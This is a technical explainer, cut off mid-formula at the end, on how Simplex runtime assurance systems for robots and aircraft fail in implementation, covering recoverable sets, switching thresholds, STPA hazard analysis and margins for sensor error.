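# How Simplex runtime assurance systems fail in implementation, and how to prevent it

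## How a Simplex system works and what its safety proof assumes

In runtime assurance, a small, verified component checks a larger, unverified one while a machine is running and overrides it before it can cause harm. The Simplex architecture is the form of runtime assurance that overrides the unverified controller by switching to a simpler, verified one. Engineers use it when they want the performance of a controller they have no practical way to verify, such as a neural network, a large body of flight software or a human operator.

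*A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos et al., 2013) traces the idea to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which developed Simplex, and to Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, which developed a similar scheme for aircraft. Lui Sha published the underlying principle in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) interprets it as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the result has the safety of one and the features of the other.

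A Simplex design comes with a proof that a model of the machine stays safe. The proof applies to the real machine only if certain assumptions about its sensors, timing, hardware and software hold. An engineer who violates one of these assumptions can build an unsafe machine from a correct design.

### The components and one control cycle

The primary controller is the high-performance, unverified controller that normally runs the machine. The backup controller is simple, verified and designed to keep the machine safe, usually with some loss of performance. The monitor, also verified, reads the machine's state (its position, speed and anything else that affects safety) and selects which controller is in command. The switch connects that controller's output to the actuators, such as motors, brakes or control surfaces. Other papers often call the primary the advanced or complex controller, the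 backup the baseline or safety controller, and the monitor the decision module.

In the best-known example, the primary controller is a human pilot. When the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detects an imminent crash, it flies one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Recent work also uses learned controllers as the primary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies Simplex to a wheeled robot whose primary had learned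 to steer by imitating examples. The robot's monitor took 0.028 ms per decision on average and 4.13 ms at worst, which is under a tenth of the control period.

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, set out the monitor's work as a short algorithm, which it repeats at a fixed interval:

1. Read the machine's current state and the command the primary is giving.
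2. Compute every state the machine could reach under that command before the next decision.
3. Check that none of those states violates a safety requirement, and that the backup could still rescue the machine from wherever it ends up.
4. If both checks succeed, leave the primary in command. Otherwise, switch to the backup.

These steps don't check whether the primary's command is a good one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains this by comparison with sorting a list. A program can check the sorted list and fall back on a slow, reliable sorting routine if it is wrong. A steering command usually has no such test, but it is safe to carry out a command of unknown quality if the simple controller can still handle the resulting state. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should keep the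 aircraft within the stability envelope of a second controller derived from the 747's much older control laws.

The order in which the components run also matters. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a single-processor design in which the backup runs first in every cycle and writes its command to the actuator buffer. The primary runs next. The monitor runs last and replaces the backup's command with the primary's only if that is safe. If the monitor fails to produce an answer, the backup's command therefore stays in place.

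Designs also differ on when the primary gets control back. The simplest return it as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make the machine switch rapidly between controllers. Others keep the backup in control until the machine meets a separate release condition. In *SOTER*, a programming framework that Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) tested on drones, the backup steers the machine into a smaller, "safer" region before the primary resumes.

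### Why the edge of the safe set is too late

The safe set contains every state in which the machine violates no safety requirement. For a rover driving towards a wall, it contains every state in which the rover has not hit the wall, at any speed. A state in the safe set can still make a later violation unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour, which has not violated any requirement yet but is certain to crash.

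The recoverable set leaves such states out. It contains only the states from which the backup can keep the machine in the safe set from then on, given the brakes and motors the machine actually has. Yang and colleagues put no time limit on "from then on", because in general there is no known bound on how long the backup needs to overcome the machine's momentum. (Readers who go to the sources should know that Hobbs and colleagues call the first of these sets the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for the second.)

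Suppose the rover is travelling at v = 2 m/s and its backup controller brakes at b = 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), which is 1 m. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses the same expression in its machine-checked proofs of collision avoidance. At this speed, every position less than 1 m from the wall is inside the safe set but outside the recoverable set. If the monitor ordered full braking only when the rover was half a metre away, the rover would still hit the wall at 1.4 m/s.

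*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of learned controllers in mobile phone networks, calls confusing these two sets a common error in applied runtime assurance and describes a monitor that trips between them as "late by construction". The sets coincide only when the backup can hold the machine steady right at the boundary, which it cannot do for a vehicle with momentum.

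The recoverable set depends on both the backup and the machine it controls. Weaker brakes shrink the set, even if the wall and the safety requirement stay the same. Al-Eryani also requires the backup to have more control authority than the primary, arguing that it otherwise cannot undo what the primary did. That requirement is sensible for a plant whose deviations grow by themselves, but the rover doesn't need it, because a backup with a weaker brake only has to take over further from the wall.

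For most machines, the recoverable set has no formula as simple as v²/(2b), so engineers approximate it with a smaller set that they can prove lies inside it. With a linear model, they can compute an ellipsoid of states that the machine never leaves while the backup is in control. Yang and colleagues compute a barrier certificate, a function that is positive on every unsafe state, is zero or negative where the machine starts, and cannot become positive while the backup is in control. Engineers can also simulate the backup's manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. If the approximation is too small, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily and reduces performance, but an approximation that extends beyond the recoverable set is dangerous.

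### The proof in outline

A real monitor has to act before the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable set, because the machine keeps moving while the monitor measures, computes and switches. The switching threshold therefore lies inside the set, at a distance from the edge that depends on the reaction time, τ. This is the longest time between the last measurement that passed the monitor's test and the moment the backup's command acts on the machine.

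The test is as follows. Let R be the recoverable set, and let Reach(x, τ) be all the states the machine could pass through within time τ of state x, under any command the primary is able to give. The monitor leaves the primary in command only if

Reach(x, τ) ⊆ R,

that is, only if every one of those states is recoverable.

Suppose the machine starts in a state that passes the test. For the next τ seconds it can only be in recoverable states, all of which are safe. Before that time runs out, either a new measurement passes the test, which guarantees another τ seconds from that measurement, or the backup takes effect. If the backup takes effect, the machine is still in a recoverable state, so by definition the backup keeps it safe from then on. Repeating the argument at each measurement covers the machine's whole operation.

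Yang and colleagues prove their version by the same kind of induction, with the interval between decisions in place of τ. Their monitor uses the command the primary has just issued, which cannot change until the next decision. It therefore has fewer reachable states to check and can let the primary take the system closer to the safety boundary. A monitor that allows for every possible command must keep the system farther from that boundary, but it doesn't need access to the current command.

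The safety proof assumes nothing about the primary except limits on what it can make the machine do, so it holds whether the primary is excellent, broken or hostile. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a probabilistic version of this result. Its bound on risk stays the same if another controller replaces the primary, even an adversarial one and even in the middle of a run, provided that no command bypasses the monitor. This is most of the appeal for engineers, because they can update the primary without repeating the safety verification. Hobbs and colleagues caution, however, that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary, not replace it.

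### The threshold for an ideal rover

To turn the test into a distance for the rover, assume the worst about the primary: from the moment of the last good measurement, it accelerates towards the wall at the most the motors allow, a = 1 m/s². During the reaction time the rover covers vτ + aτ²/2 and speeds up to v + aτ. The backup then has to stop it from that higher speed. The threshold distance is the sum:

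d = vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

With perfect sensing and a reaction time of 0.05 s, the rover travels 0.10 m at its original speed, about 1 mm more because it is accelerating, and 1.05 m under braking. The total is 1.15 m, so a measurement passes if the rover is at least that far from the wall.

The rover needs the extra 15 cm beyond the stopping distance. If the backup's command took effect 0.05 s after a reading of exactly 1 m, and the primary had been accelerating in the meantime, the rover would hit the wall at nearly 0.8 m/s. The threshold also depends on speed (at 1 m/s it is only 0.33 m), so the monitor has to recompute it in each cycle.

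A threshold of 3 m would leave ample room for error, but the backup would interrupt the primary constantly, and people would stop tolerating it. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot predicted that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them with no protection. A useful threshold has to include a margin for each real source of error and not much more. The figure of 1.15 m includes no margin for a wrong distance reading, a late computation or a worn brake.

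### What the built machine has to satisfy

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes assumptions as the bridge between a model and a deployed system. If the model has the guaranteed property and the assumptions hold for the real machine, the machine has the property too. If an assumption fails, the theorem remains true but no longer applies to the machine. A Simplex implementation can violate these assumptions in five places.

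- The monitor reads the true state. If the sensor reports 1.20 m when the wall is 1.10 m away, the rover passes a test that it should fail. Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's state estimates are accurate within bounds, and Abdi and colleagues assume that faults do not alter sensor readings.
- The switch happens in time. The proof covers τ seconds after a good measurement and nothing beyond. Sha lists timeliness among the properties that engineers must verify, alongside the correctness of the simple component.
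- The backup works when the monitor calls on it. Its code has to run, and the brakes have to deliver the 2 m/s² in the model. It must also survive whatever disabled the primary, which is doubtful if the two share a processor, a power supply or an operating system.
- Nothing has altered the monitor. A verified program gives no protection once a fault or an intruder has changed its code or its stored threshold. Sha's term for this requirement is protection.
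- The actuators obey. The chosen command has to reach the brakes unchanged, the brakes have to carry it out, and the primary must have no other route to the motors.

The architecture does not guarantee any of these conditions. Abdi and colleagues note that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the primary, so the safety guarantee is lost if an operating-system crash stops the backup or the monitor. Yang and colleagues likewise assume reliable hardware, since Simplex was never intended to tolerate hardware failures. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) notes that in a safety case, the structured argument a developer presents to an assessor, separating the components on a diagram does not establish that they are independent. The developer still has to analyse what they share, verify that the monitor detects hazards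 early enough and show that the backup can keep the machine in the relevant safe set.

Published designs vary in how fully they state their assumptions. Abdi and colleagues list nine numbered assumptions, and an assessor can check a product against each. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found that those about sensing and perception were frequently underspecified. Their survey left out the literature on real-time scheduling and security, which is likely to contain much of the work on late switches and altered monitors. An engineer who starts from a published proof should therefore expect to add some assumptions for their own machine.

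## Listing the ways the switch to the backup can go wrong

An engineer who knows the five assumptions still has to work out what happens when one is false and how to detect it. The same false assumption can cause different accidents. For example, a wrong distance reading can keep the rover from braking at the wall, or make it brake in an empty room, so it is easier to start from the accident and work back to the causes.

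Nancy Leveson's method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), can be used to list the ways the switch to the backup can go wrong. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A Simplex monitor can also fail when its code is correct but acts on a misleading signal.

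### From a diagram to a list of unsafe commands

The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the rover, the main hazard is leaving the recoverable set. The analyst can also list stopping for no reason, because STPA includes losses that harm only the mission.

The next step is to draw a diagram showing which parts of the system control or send information to others. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the aviation standard for runtime assurance, describes the components the diagram would need. For the rover, arrows run from the distance sensor to both controllers and the monitor, from those three to the switch, and from the switch to the brakes and motors.

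Even this small diagram shows that the monitor gets no feedback about which controller is actually in command. If the switch sticks, the monitor will record that the backup has taken over while the primary stays in control. Leveson and Thomas list this as a common flaw, in which a controller operates as if its earlier command worked and no feedback shows otherwise.

For each command, the analyst then asks whether a hazard could follow if the controller

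- does not give it,
- gives it when it should not,
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- holds it for too long or too short a time.

Each "yes" becomes a sentence that states the real situation and the hazard, such as "The monitor does not order the switch to the backup while the rover is moving at 2 m/s less than 1.15 m from the wall, so the rover can leave the recoverable set." Describing the situation as "while the monitor reads 1.20 m" would be a mistake, because that reading is only one possible cause of the missing switch, and a crashed monitor would have the same effect. Reversing the sentence gives the requirement that the monitor must order the switch in that situation.

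Finally, the analyst looks for causes. The monitor might give a bad command because it has failed, its algorithm is wrong, another controller has sent it bad input, or its information about the machine is wrong. The analyst also has to consider good commands that have no effect, for example because the brakes have lost pressure.

### Missing, false, late and wrongly ended switches

Asking the four questions about the command "switch to backup" identifies four failures: a missing switch, a false switch, a late switch and a wrongly ended switch. The same questions should also be asked about the return to the primary. Some of the answers overlap, because ending a switch too soon also means returning too early.

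| Failure | Example of a cause | Symptom in the logs | Consequence for the rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing switch | The sensor reads too high, or the monitor has crashed | An independent position record crosses the threshold, with no switch entry | It hits the wall with the primary in command |
| False switch | Sensor noise near the threshold, or too large a margin | A switch entry while the independent record shows ample room | It stops needlessly, and operators may disable the monitor |
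| Late switch | The monitor's computation overruns its cycle | More than 0.05 s between the last passing reading and the backup's command taking effect | It may hit the wall while braking |
| Switch ended too soon | The monitor returns control as soon as its test passes | A burst of short switches | It jerks towards the wall, and each handover is another chance for a late switch |
| Return missing or late | The backup cannot reach the release condition | A switch entry with no return | It stays stopped until someone intervenes |
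| Return given wrongly | An operator restarts the primary too close to the wall | A return entry while the independent record is inside the threshold | The backup may be unable to rescue it |

The independent record matters because the monitor's own log contains the same wrong reading that kept the monitor from switching to the backup, so the failure looks like normal driving in that log.

A switch to the backup can end too soon. Suppose the rover's primary is holding a steady 2 m/s as the rover crosses the threshold. The backup takes effect 0.05 s later, 1.05 m from the wall, and would stop the rover 5 cm short of it. But the threshold shrinks as the rover slows down, so the monitor's test passes again at about 0.64 m/s, 15 cm from the wall. If the monitor then returns control to the primary, the primary keeps driving towards the wall, the next reading fails the test and the backup takes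 over again.

The engineer could prevent this by requiring half a metre of clearance before the primary resumes. However, a backup that can only brake would never reach that clearance, so the primary would never resume. Either the backup has to be able to reverse, or a person has to move the rover.

Recent tests of robot monitors show how false and late alarms can escape notice. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors for robots whose neural network controllers turn images and instructions into movements. One monitor, tuned for a false-alarm rate of 5%, had a rate of 26.5% in the test. Another, which counted the steps since the robot last made progress, scored 0.979 out of 1 at telling failed runs from successful ones, but its alarms came too late for the robot to recover. Every failure in the data was a timeout, so the high score came largely from the length of the runs. Corrected for length,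 the score fell to 0.637, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. These were not verified Simplex monitors, but an engineer testing one could also overlook late alarms by counting only how many dangers it detected, without checking whether it detected them in time.

A system can also fail after switching to the backup in time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 30 cases in which its own system failed. The backup activated in all 30 but was not sufficient, while detection was missing or late in only nine. The problem in most of these cases therefore seems to have been the backup rather than the monitor.

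### A hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman

The most detailed published example comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analysed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. (Kerianne Hobbs also led the survey of runtime assurance cited earlier.) In the test, a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. Three layers would keep it safe:

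- A filter changes the network's commands as little as possible to avoid a collision and keep the aircraft inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around the test area.
- An envelope monitor checks quantities such as angle of attack and airspeed, and switches control to a safety pilot if one exceeds its limit.
- The safety pilot watches everything and can take over at any time.

In Simplex terms, the network and its filter together are the primary, and the pilot is the backup.

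These layers are not fully independent, because the same airframe signal supplies the aircraft's state to the network, the filter, the envelope monitor, the data recorder and the pilot's instruments. If that signal is wrong, the study relies on the pilot to compare the instruments with the view out of the window. The pilot is then the only one of the three layers that protects against bad sensor data, and an uncrewed aircraft would not have a pilot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that in robots generally, shared failures in sensing, models or timing can defeat both the check on a command and the fallback.

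Before the detailed analysis, Hobbs and colleagues used interviews with stakeholders to list 14 "common cause scenarios". They use the term for any known condition that could lead to a hazard, so the list includes entries such as "An aircraft is on a collision course", which is not a common-cause fault because it disables nothing. But GPS dropout, data loss and loss of sensing can each affect several layers at once, and a distracted or unconscious pilot cannot act as the last layer. Only one scenario, a malicious actor gaining control of the aircraft, is linked to all six hazards in the study. The list does not include estimates of the likelihood of these shared failures, which require a separate analysis.

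The study's appendix goes through the signals between components one at a time. These are some of its requirements for the filter and the component that selects between the filter and the pilot:

| What goes wrong | Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The filter sends an unsafe command | Faulty position data | Check inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot if they are unreasonable |
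| | No command arrives from the network | Use the network's last command in computing a response |
| | A fault in the filter's computation | Duplicate the computation, check its result or have the pilot ready to take over |
| The filter's command is late | The components' clocks disagree | Synchronise them |
| | The computation takes too long | Finish within part of the time slot |
| No command arrives from the filter | Data loss on the way to the selector | Alert the pilot and switch to pilot control |
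| The filter cannot protect the aircraft | Someone turns it back on when the aircraft is already too close | Warn the crew before they turn it on |

Some of these are easy to check, such as the requirement that a computation fit its time slot. Others need more work before an assessor can use them. One allows the filter to reuse the network's last command, for instance, but sets no limit on that command's age. Hobbs and colleagues describe the tables as work in progress and leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms for the design stage.

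The envelope monitor's switch command has a more serious weakness. The study attributes both a missing switch and a late one to a fault in the monitor, and its remedy for both is to tell the pilot and default to pilot control. This helps only if something detects the fault. A monitor that is merely slow may report no fault, and then the default would not apply. Catching a late switch requires a timer outside the monitor.

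The tables for the filter and the envelope monitor also omit interventions that last too long or end too soon, and anything that could go wrong when the network regains control. This is reasonable for the envelope monitor, because its switch ends the test and leaves the pilot flying, but not for the filter, which can return control to the network at any moment.

Later flights of a similar system showed why that question matters. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that was one of two aircraft considered for Have Leash. The system gradually blends a backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands as the aircraft nears a limit. A human pilot, not a neural network, deliberately tried to break the limits in 14 test scenarios, and the system kept the aircraft within its altitude and geofence limits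 throughout.

But when the pilot kept pushing towards the minimum altitude, the aircraft bounced gently up and down for almost a minute as authority passed back and forth. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the pilot less authority near the minimum altitude, but chose not to. The system also intervened earlier than necessary there, a mild form of false switch. The force on the aircraft overshot its limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the model.

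The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that handover logic between redundant systems adds its own failure modes, and that researchers working on safety algorithms give these failures too little attention.

### The assumption that nobody interferes

Hobbs and colleagues assume an "uncontested environment, with no adversarial interactions", which is sensible for a daytime test over a controlled range with a pilot on board. Two of their 14 scenarios involve a malicious actor, but no requirement in their tables addresses either, so anyone who reuses the list for a product will have the same gap.

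Leveson and Thomas suggest asking, for each cause, whether an adversary could bring it about. "The distance reading is too high" then covers a falsified reading as well as a faulty sensor.

Judging how much these new entries matter is harder. Random errors make a monitor miss dangers at some rate, which an engineer can measure and reduce. An adversary can choose the errors, so a low miss rate in testing gives no assurance. Al-Eryani argues that adversarial measurements turn the failure "from a rate into a discontinuity", and reports finding no earlier statement of the runtime assurance guarantee that allows for such measurements.

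### What a list made by analysts can miss

Leveson and Thomas describe their four categories of unsafe command as "provably complete", but that applies only to the categories. Analysts still have to think of the situations and causes, and they can only find those that their diagram and assumptions allow.

The diagram leaves out physical layout, for example, so it would not show that the monitor and the primary sit in one box, where a fire could destroy both. The handbook gives an example from 2013 of why such connections matter. An aircraft battery malfunctioned and produced smoke. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the smoke-removal system, so the valves that should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft could not move.

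Most analyses of machines with learned components also leave out the development process, so they would miss a cause such as poor training data. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 such analyses and found that 29 modelled only the system in operation. This omission matters less for the primary in a Simplex system, because the safety proof does not depend on how well the primary works, but it matters a great deal if a neural network produces the distance reading that the monitor uses.

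*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to controllers that learn by trial and error. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found language models effective at systematically working through a checklist of unsafe commands. Language models can help a team find unsafe commands it would have missed, but people still have to decide which ones are real and what to do about them.

Some omissions will become apparent only in operation, so the list should also determine what the machine records. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying five things for each monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the rule for deciding that the assumption has failed, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the problem. For a stale distance reading on the rover, the signal would be the reading's age in each cycle, the response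 would be to brake before the reaction time runs out, and an operator would have to check the sensor before the primary resumed. The paper also recommends watching for gradual changes. If the backup takes over more often each week, the safety margin may be shrinking even though every switch has worked.

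## Setting the switching threshold when the state is only estimated

The rover's threshold of 1.15 m is correct only if the monitor has the rover's exact distance and speed. Real monitors test an estimate, x̂, that differs from the true state, x. Some take the estimate directly from a sensor, while others use an estimator, a program that combines several readings with a model of how the machine moves. If the errors are accidental, an engineer can usually find a limit on them or measure how often they occur, and then adjust the threshold. Measurements that an attacker has falsified need other defences.

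### How a correct test gives the wrong answer

The most familiar error is noise, the random variation between one reading and the next. Suppose the rover is 1.05 m from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s, but its sensors report 1.15 m and 2.0 m/s. The reported state just passes the monitor's check, but the true state would fail it, because the threshold at 2.1 m/s is 1.26 m. If the primary is accelerating and the backup takes effect 0.05 s later, the rover hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s, even though the monitor's code worked as specified.

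Averaging several readings reduces noise but does not reduce bias, an error that stays the same from one reading to the next. If an engineer mounts the distance sensor 10 cm behind the front bumper and forgets to subtract the 10 cm, every reading is 10 cm too high.

Stale data can be worse. At 2 m/s, a reading that is 0.1 s old overstates the distance by 0.2 m. A sensor that freezes and keeps repeating "3 m" passes every test until the rover hits the wall. This is why the monitor has to check each reading's age. (Averaging also makes an estimate older, and that delay belongs in the reaction time.)

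An estimator can also diverge, meaning its error keeps growing. The most common type, the Kalman filter, predicts the next state from a model, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between it and the new measurement. It also computes a covariance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The basic filter calculates this covariance from the noise levels the engineer specified, not from its actual errors. If the model doesn't account for wheel slip and the wheels slide on a wet floor, the calculated uncertainty can stay at a few centimetres while the real error grows to a metre.

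Comparing each new measurement with the filter's prediction can reveal errors that the covariance doesn't reflect. If the differences are repeatedly larger than the covariance implies, the estimate is too unreliable for the monitor's test, and the monitor should switch to the backup controller.

### A margin for errors with a known limit

Suppose the engineer can show that the estimate is never wrong by more than a known amount. Let E(x̂) be the set of all states within that error of the estimate. The monitor now leaves the primary in command only if

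Reach(x, τ) ⊆ R for every x in E(x̂).

The true state is always in E(x̂), so a reading that passes this test gives the same guarantee as a perfect reading. The rest of the safety proof needs no changes.

For the rover, the worst state in the set is the one closest to the wall and moving fastest. If the distance can be wrong by e = 0.1 m and the speed by w = 0.1 m/s, the threshold becomes

d = e + (v + w)τ + aτ²/2 + (v + w + aτ)²/(2b).

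At a measured speed of 2 m/s this gives 1.36 m, which is 21 cm more than before. The distance error accounts for 10 cm of the increase and the speed error for 11 cm. The speed error matters more for faster machines, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. At 10 m/s, the same speed error would add about half a metre, while the distance error would still add 10 cm. At that speed, a better speed sensor would reduce unnecessary switching more than a better distance sensor would.

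The monitor should test the worst state in the set, not the most likely one. Al-Eryani compares three ways of using such a set. A monitor that picks one member can leave the primary in command when the true state is dangerous. A monitor that stops the machine whenever the members disagree causes needless stops. A monitor that acts on the whole set avoids both problems, and interrupts the primary only when some possible state is near the boundary.

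In machines with more complicated motion, the size of the set changes as the machine moves, so software has to recompute it in each cycle. *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* (Lan, 2023) does this with an interval observer, which estimates guaranteed upper and lower limits for the state instead of a single value. The monitor uses this interval to predict the machine's state one step ahead.

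Some runtime assurance systems adjust the primary's command continuously instead of switching to a backup. They often use a barrier function, h(x), which in this case is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The system allows only commands under which h falls more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for measurement error to this condition:

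ḣ(x̂, u) − (m₁ + m₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Here ḣ(x̂, u) is the rate at which h would change under the command u if the estimate were exact, and α sets how fast h may fall. The margins m₁ and m₂ grow with the error limit. m₂ is multiplied by the size of the command because an error in the state also makes the command's effect uncertain. Dean and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated Segway. If the error limit is too large, no available command satisfies the condition, and the system needs another fallback.

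### When the error is larger than its limit

All of these methods depend on a correct error limit. NASA's X-31 research aircraft crashed in January 1995 after an airspeed error much larger than the safety analysis had allowed for. According to NASA's account, ice formed in or on the unheated probe system that measured air pressure, which gave the flight control computers a false airspeed. The computers then configured the controls for a lower speed than the aircraft was flying. The aircraft began to oscillate, then pitched up until its angle to the oncoming air exceeded 90 degrees. It became uncontrollable, and the pilot ejected.

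The X-31 had a reversion mode, a backup that did not depend on airspeed data, but it was never selected. The accident board criticised the safety analyses by NASA and the manufacturer, Rockwell, for underestimating the effect of large errors in the air data. The analysts had assumed that the aircraft would be in its reversion mode if such an error occurred. The X-31 was not a Simplex system, but in a Simplex hazard analysis the failure to trigger its backup would count as a missing switch.

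The rover is vulnerable to the same kind of error. If its speed sensor reads 1 m/s when the true speed is 2 m/s, the formula gives a threshold of only 0.49 m, even with the error margins included. The rover would hit the wall at about 1.6 m/s.

The monitor could detect this error by comparing the sensors. If the measured distance to the wall shrinks by 2 m every second while the speed sensor reads 1 m/s, one of the sensors must be wrong, unless the wall is moving. The comparison doesn't identify which sensor has failed, but the monitor can still trigger the rover's backup, which can brake fully without a distance or speed reading. A backup that needed the faulty reading would be much less useful.

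### Errors known only as probabilities

Many sensors have no hard limit on their errors, and an engineer may know only the errors' standard deviation. Suppose the rover's distance and speed errors follow independent bell curves with standard deviations of 5 cm and 5 cm/s. Together they give the threshold comparison an error with a standard deviation of about 7.3 cm. The 21 cm margin is 2.9 times that, so roughly one reading in 470 will be wrong by more than the margin in the dangerous direction. At 20 readings per second, that is about one such error every 24 seconds. Most of these errors are harmless because the rover is far from the threshold when they occur.

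Safety standards can require much smaller probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one expected less than once in a billion flight hours. To reduce the chance of a dangerous error to one in a billion for a single reading, the rover would need a margin of six standard deviations, or 44 cm, and a threshold of 1.59 m. This calculation assumes that the bell curve is still accurate for errors that occur once in a billion readings, and almost nobody has the data to confirm that. A distance sensor that occasionally picks up a reflection will make large errors far more often than the curve predicts. A covariance is a reasonable basis for a margin against everyday noise, but it provides very little evidence about rare, large errors.

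If the estimator produces a probability for each possible state, the monitor should use all of them. In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) divide the state space into small boxes at design time. For each box and each command, a model checker (a program that examines every behaviour a model allows) computes the lowest probability that the system stays safe for a fixed number of steps. They store these probabilities in a table. At run time, the monitor looks up every state the machine might be in and weights the table's values by the estimator's probabilities.

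For example, suppose the rover's estimator gives a 90% probability that the wall is 1.4 m away and a 10% probability that it is 1.1 m away. Suppose also that the table gives safety probabilities of 99.99% and 60% for those distances. The average distance of 1.37 m looks safe, but the safety probability, weighted by how likely each distance is, is only 96%.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the monitor never overstates safety if the table is conservative and the estimator is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. They tested the method on simulated water tanks. But calibration describes only average behavior, so an estimator can be well calibrated over a year of driving and still be badly overconfident in front of glass walls. They also model perception error with a single distribution of errors recorded in simulation, which can miss errors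 that persist from one reading to the next.

A sequence of readings contains more information than the latest reading alone. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft about to land while a maintenance vehicle crosses near the runway. The aircraft's perception system reports the vehicle on the right, then in the middle, then on the left. The obvious interpretation is that the vehicle has crossed, but the readings are also consistent with it still being in the middle when the aircraft arrives.

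Junges and colleagues' monitor weights the risk of each possible state by that state's probability given all the readings so far. Nobody has reliable probabilities for what the vehicle's driver will do, so the monitor takes the highest risk over all the driver's possible choices. Tracking every possible distribution can require exponentially growing memory, but they found a model-checking method whose running time grows only polynomially.

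These monitors need a good model of the sensor and its surroundings. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) learn the model from data. They aim for "cautious" monitors, which rate the risk at least as high as an ideal monitor would. In their experiments, the learned monitors were more accurate and cautious than the alternatives, especially those that used no model.

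### Misses over a whole mission

A safety guarantee for a whole mission requires more than the miss rate for one dangerous situation. *A Neuromorphic Safety Monitor for Verifiable Runtime Assurance in Stochastic Control Loops* (Kaczmarek, 2026, *Neurocomputing*) treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor and uses its measured miss rate, false alarm rate and distribution of detection delays to derive a limit on the probability of failure over a finite period. Al-Eryani calls this the strongest existing statement of the runtime assurance guarantee for an imperfect monitor, but points out that it applies only to errors that occur at random with known rates.

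A much simpler calculation illustrates why an engineer has to measure late detections as well as misses. Suppose the rover approaches the wall N times during a mission. On each approach, the monitor misses the danger with probability m, or detects it too late with probability l. If the backup always works when the monitor calls it in time, the probability of at least one collision is at most

N(m + l).

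With 1,000 approaches, a miss probability of 1 in 100,000 and a late-detection probability of 4 in 100,000, the limit is 5%. An engineer who measured only the misses would have calculated 1%. The limit grows with the number of approaches, so a probabilistic guarantee has to specify the length of the mission, which the original safety proof did not.

Adding the probabilities in this way is valid even if the errors on different approaches are related, but multiplying them requires the errors to be independent. Suppose an engineer moves the threshold outwards so that the monitor gets three readings on each approach, and detecting the wall in any one of them would trigger the backup in time. Sensors tend to miss things for reasons that last, such as a dark surface or a pane of glass. If each reading misses the wall 1% of the time and 90% of misses are followed by another miss, the probability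 of three misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.8%. This is 8,100 times the one in a million that the engineer would get by treating the misses as independent.

The remedy is to measure the miss rate per approach, not per reading, and to include dark walls and glass in the tests. Even then, the rate may not carry over to new conditions. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* makes this dependence explicit. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) considers a monitor calibrated on n recorded failures and shows that

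P(miss) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

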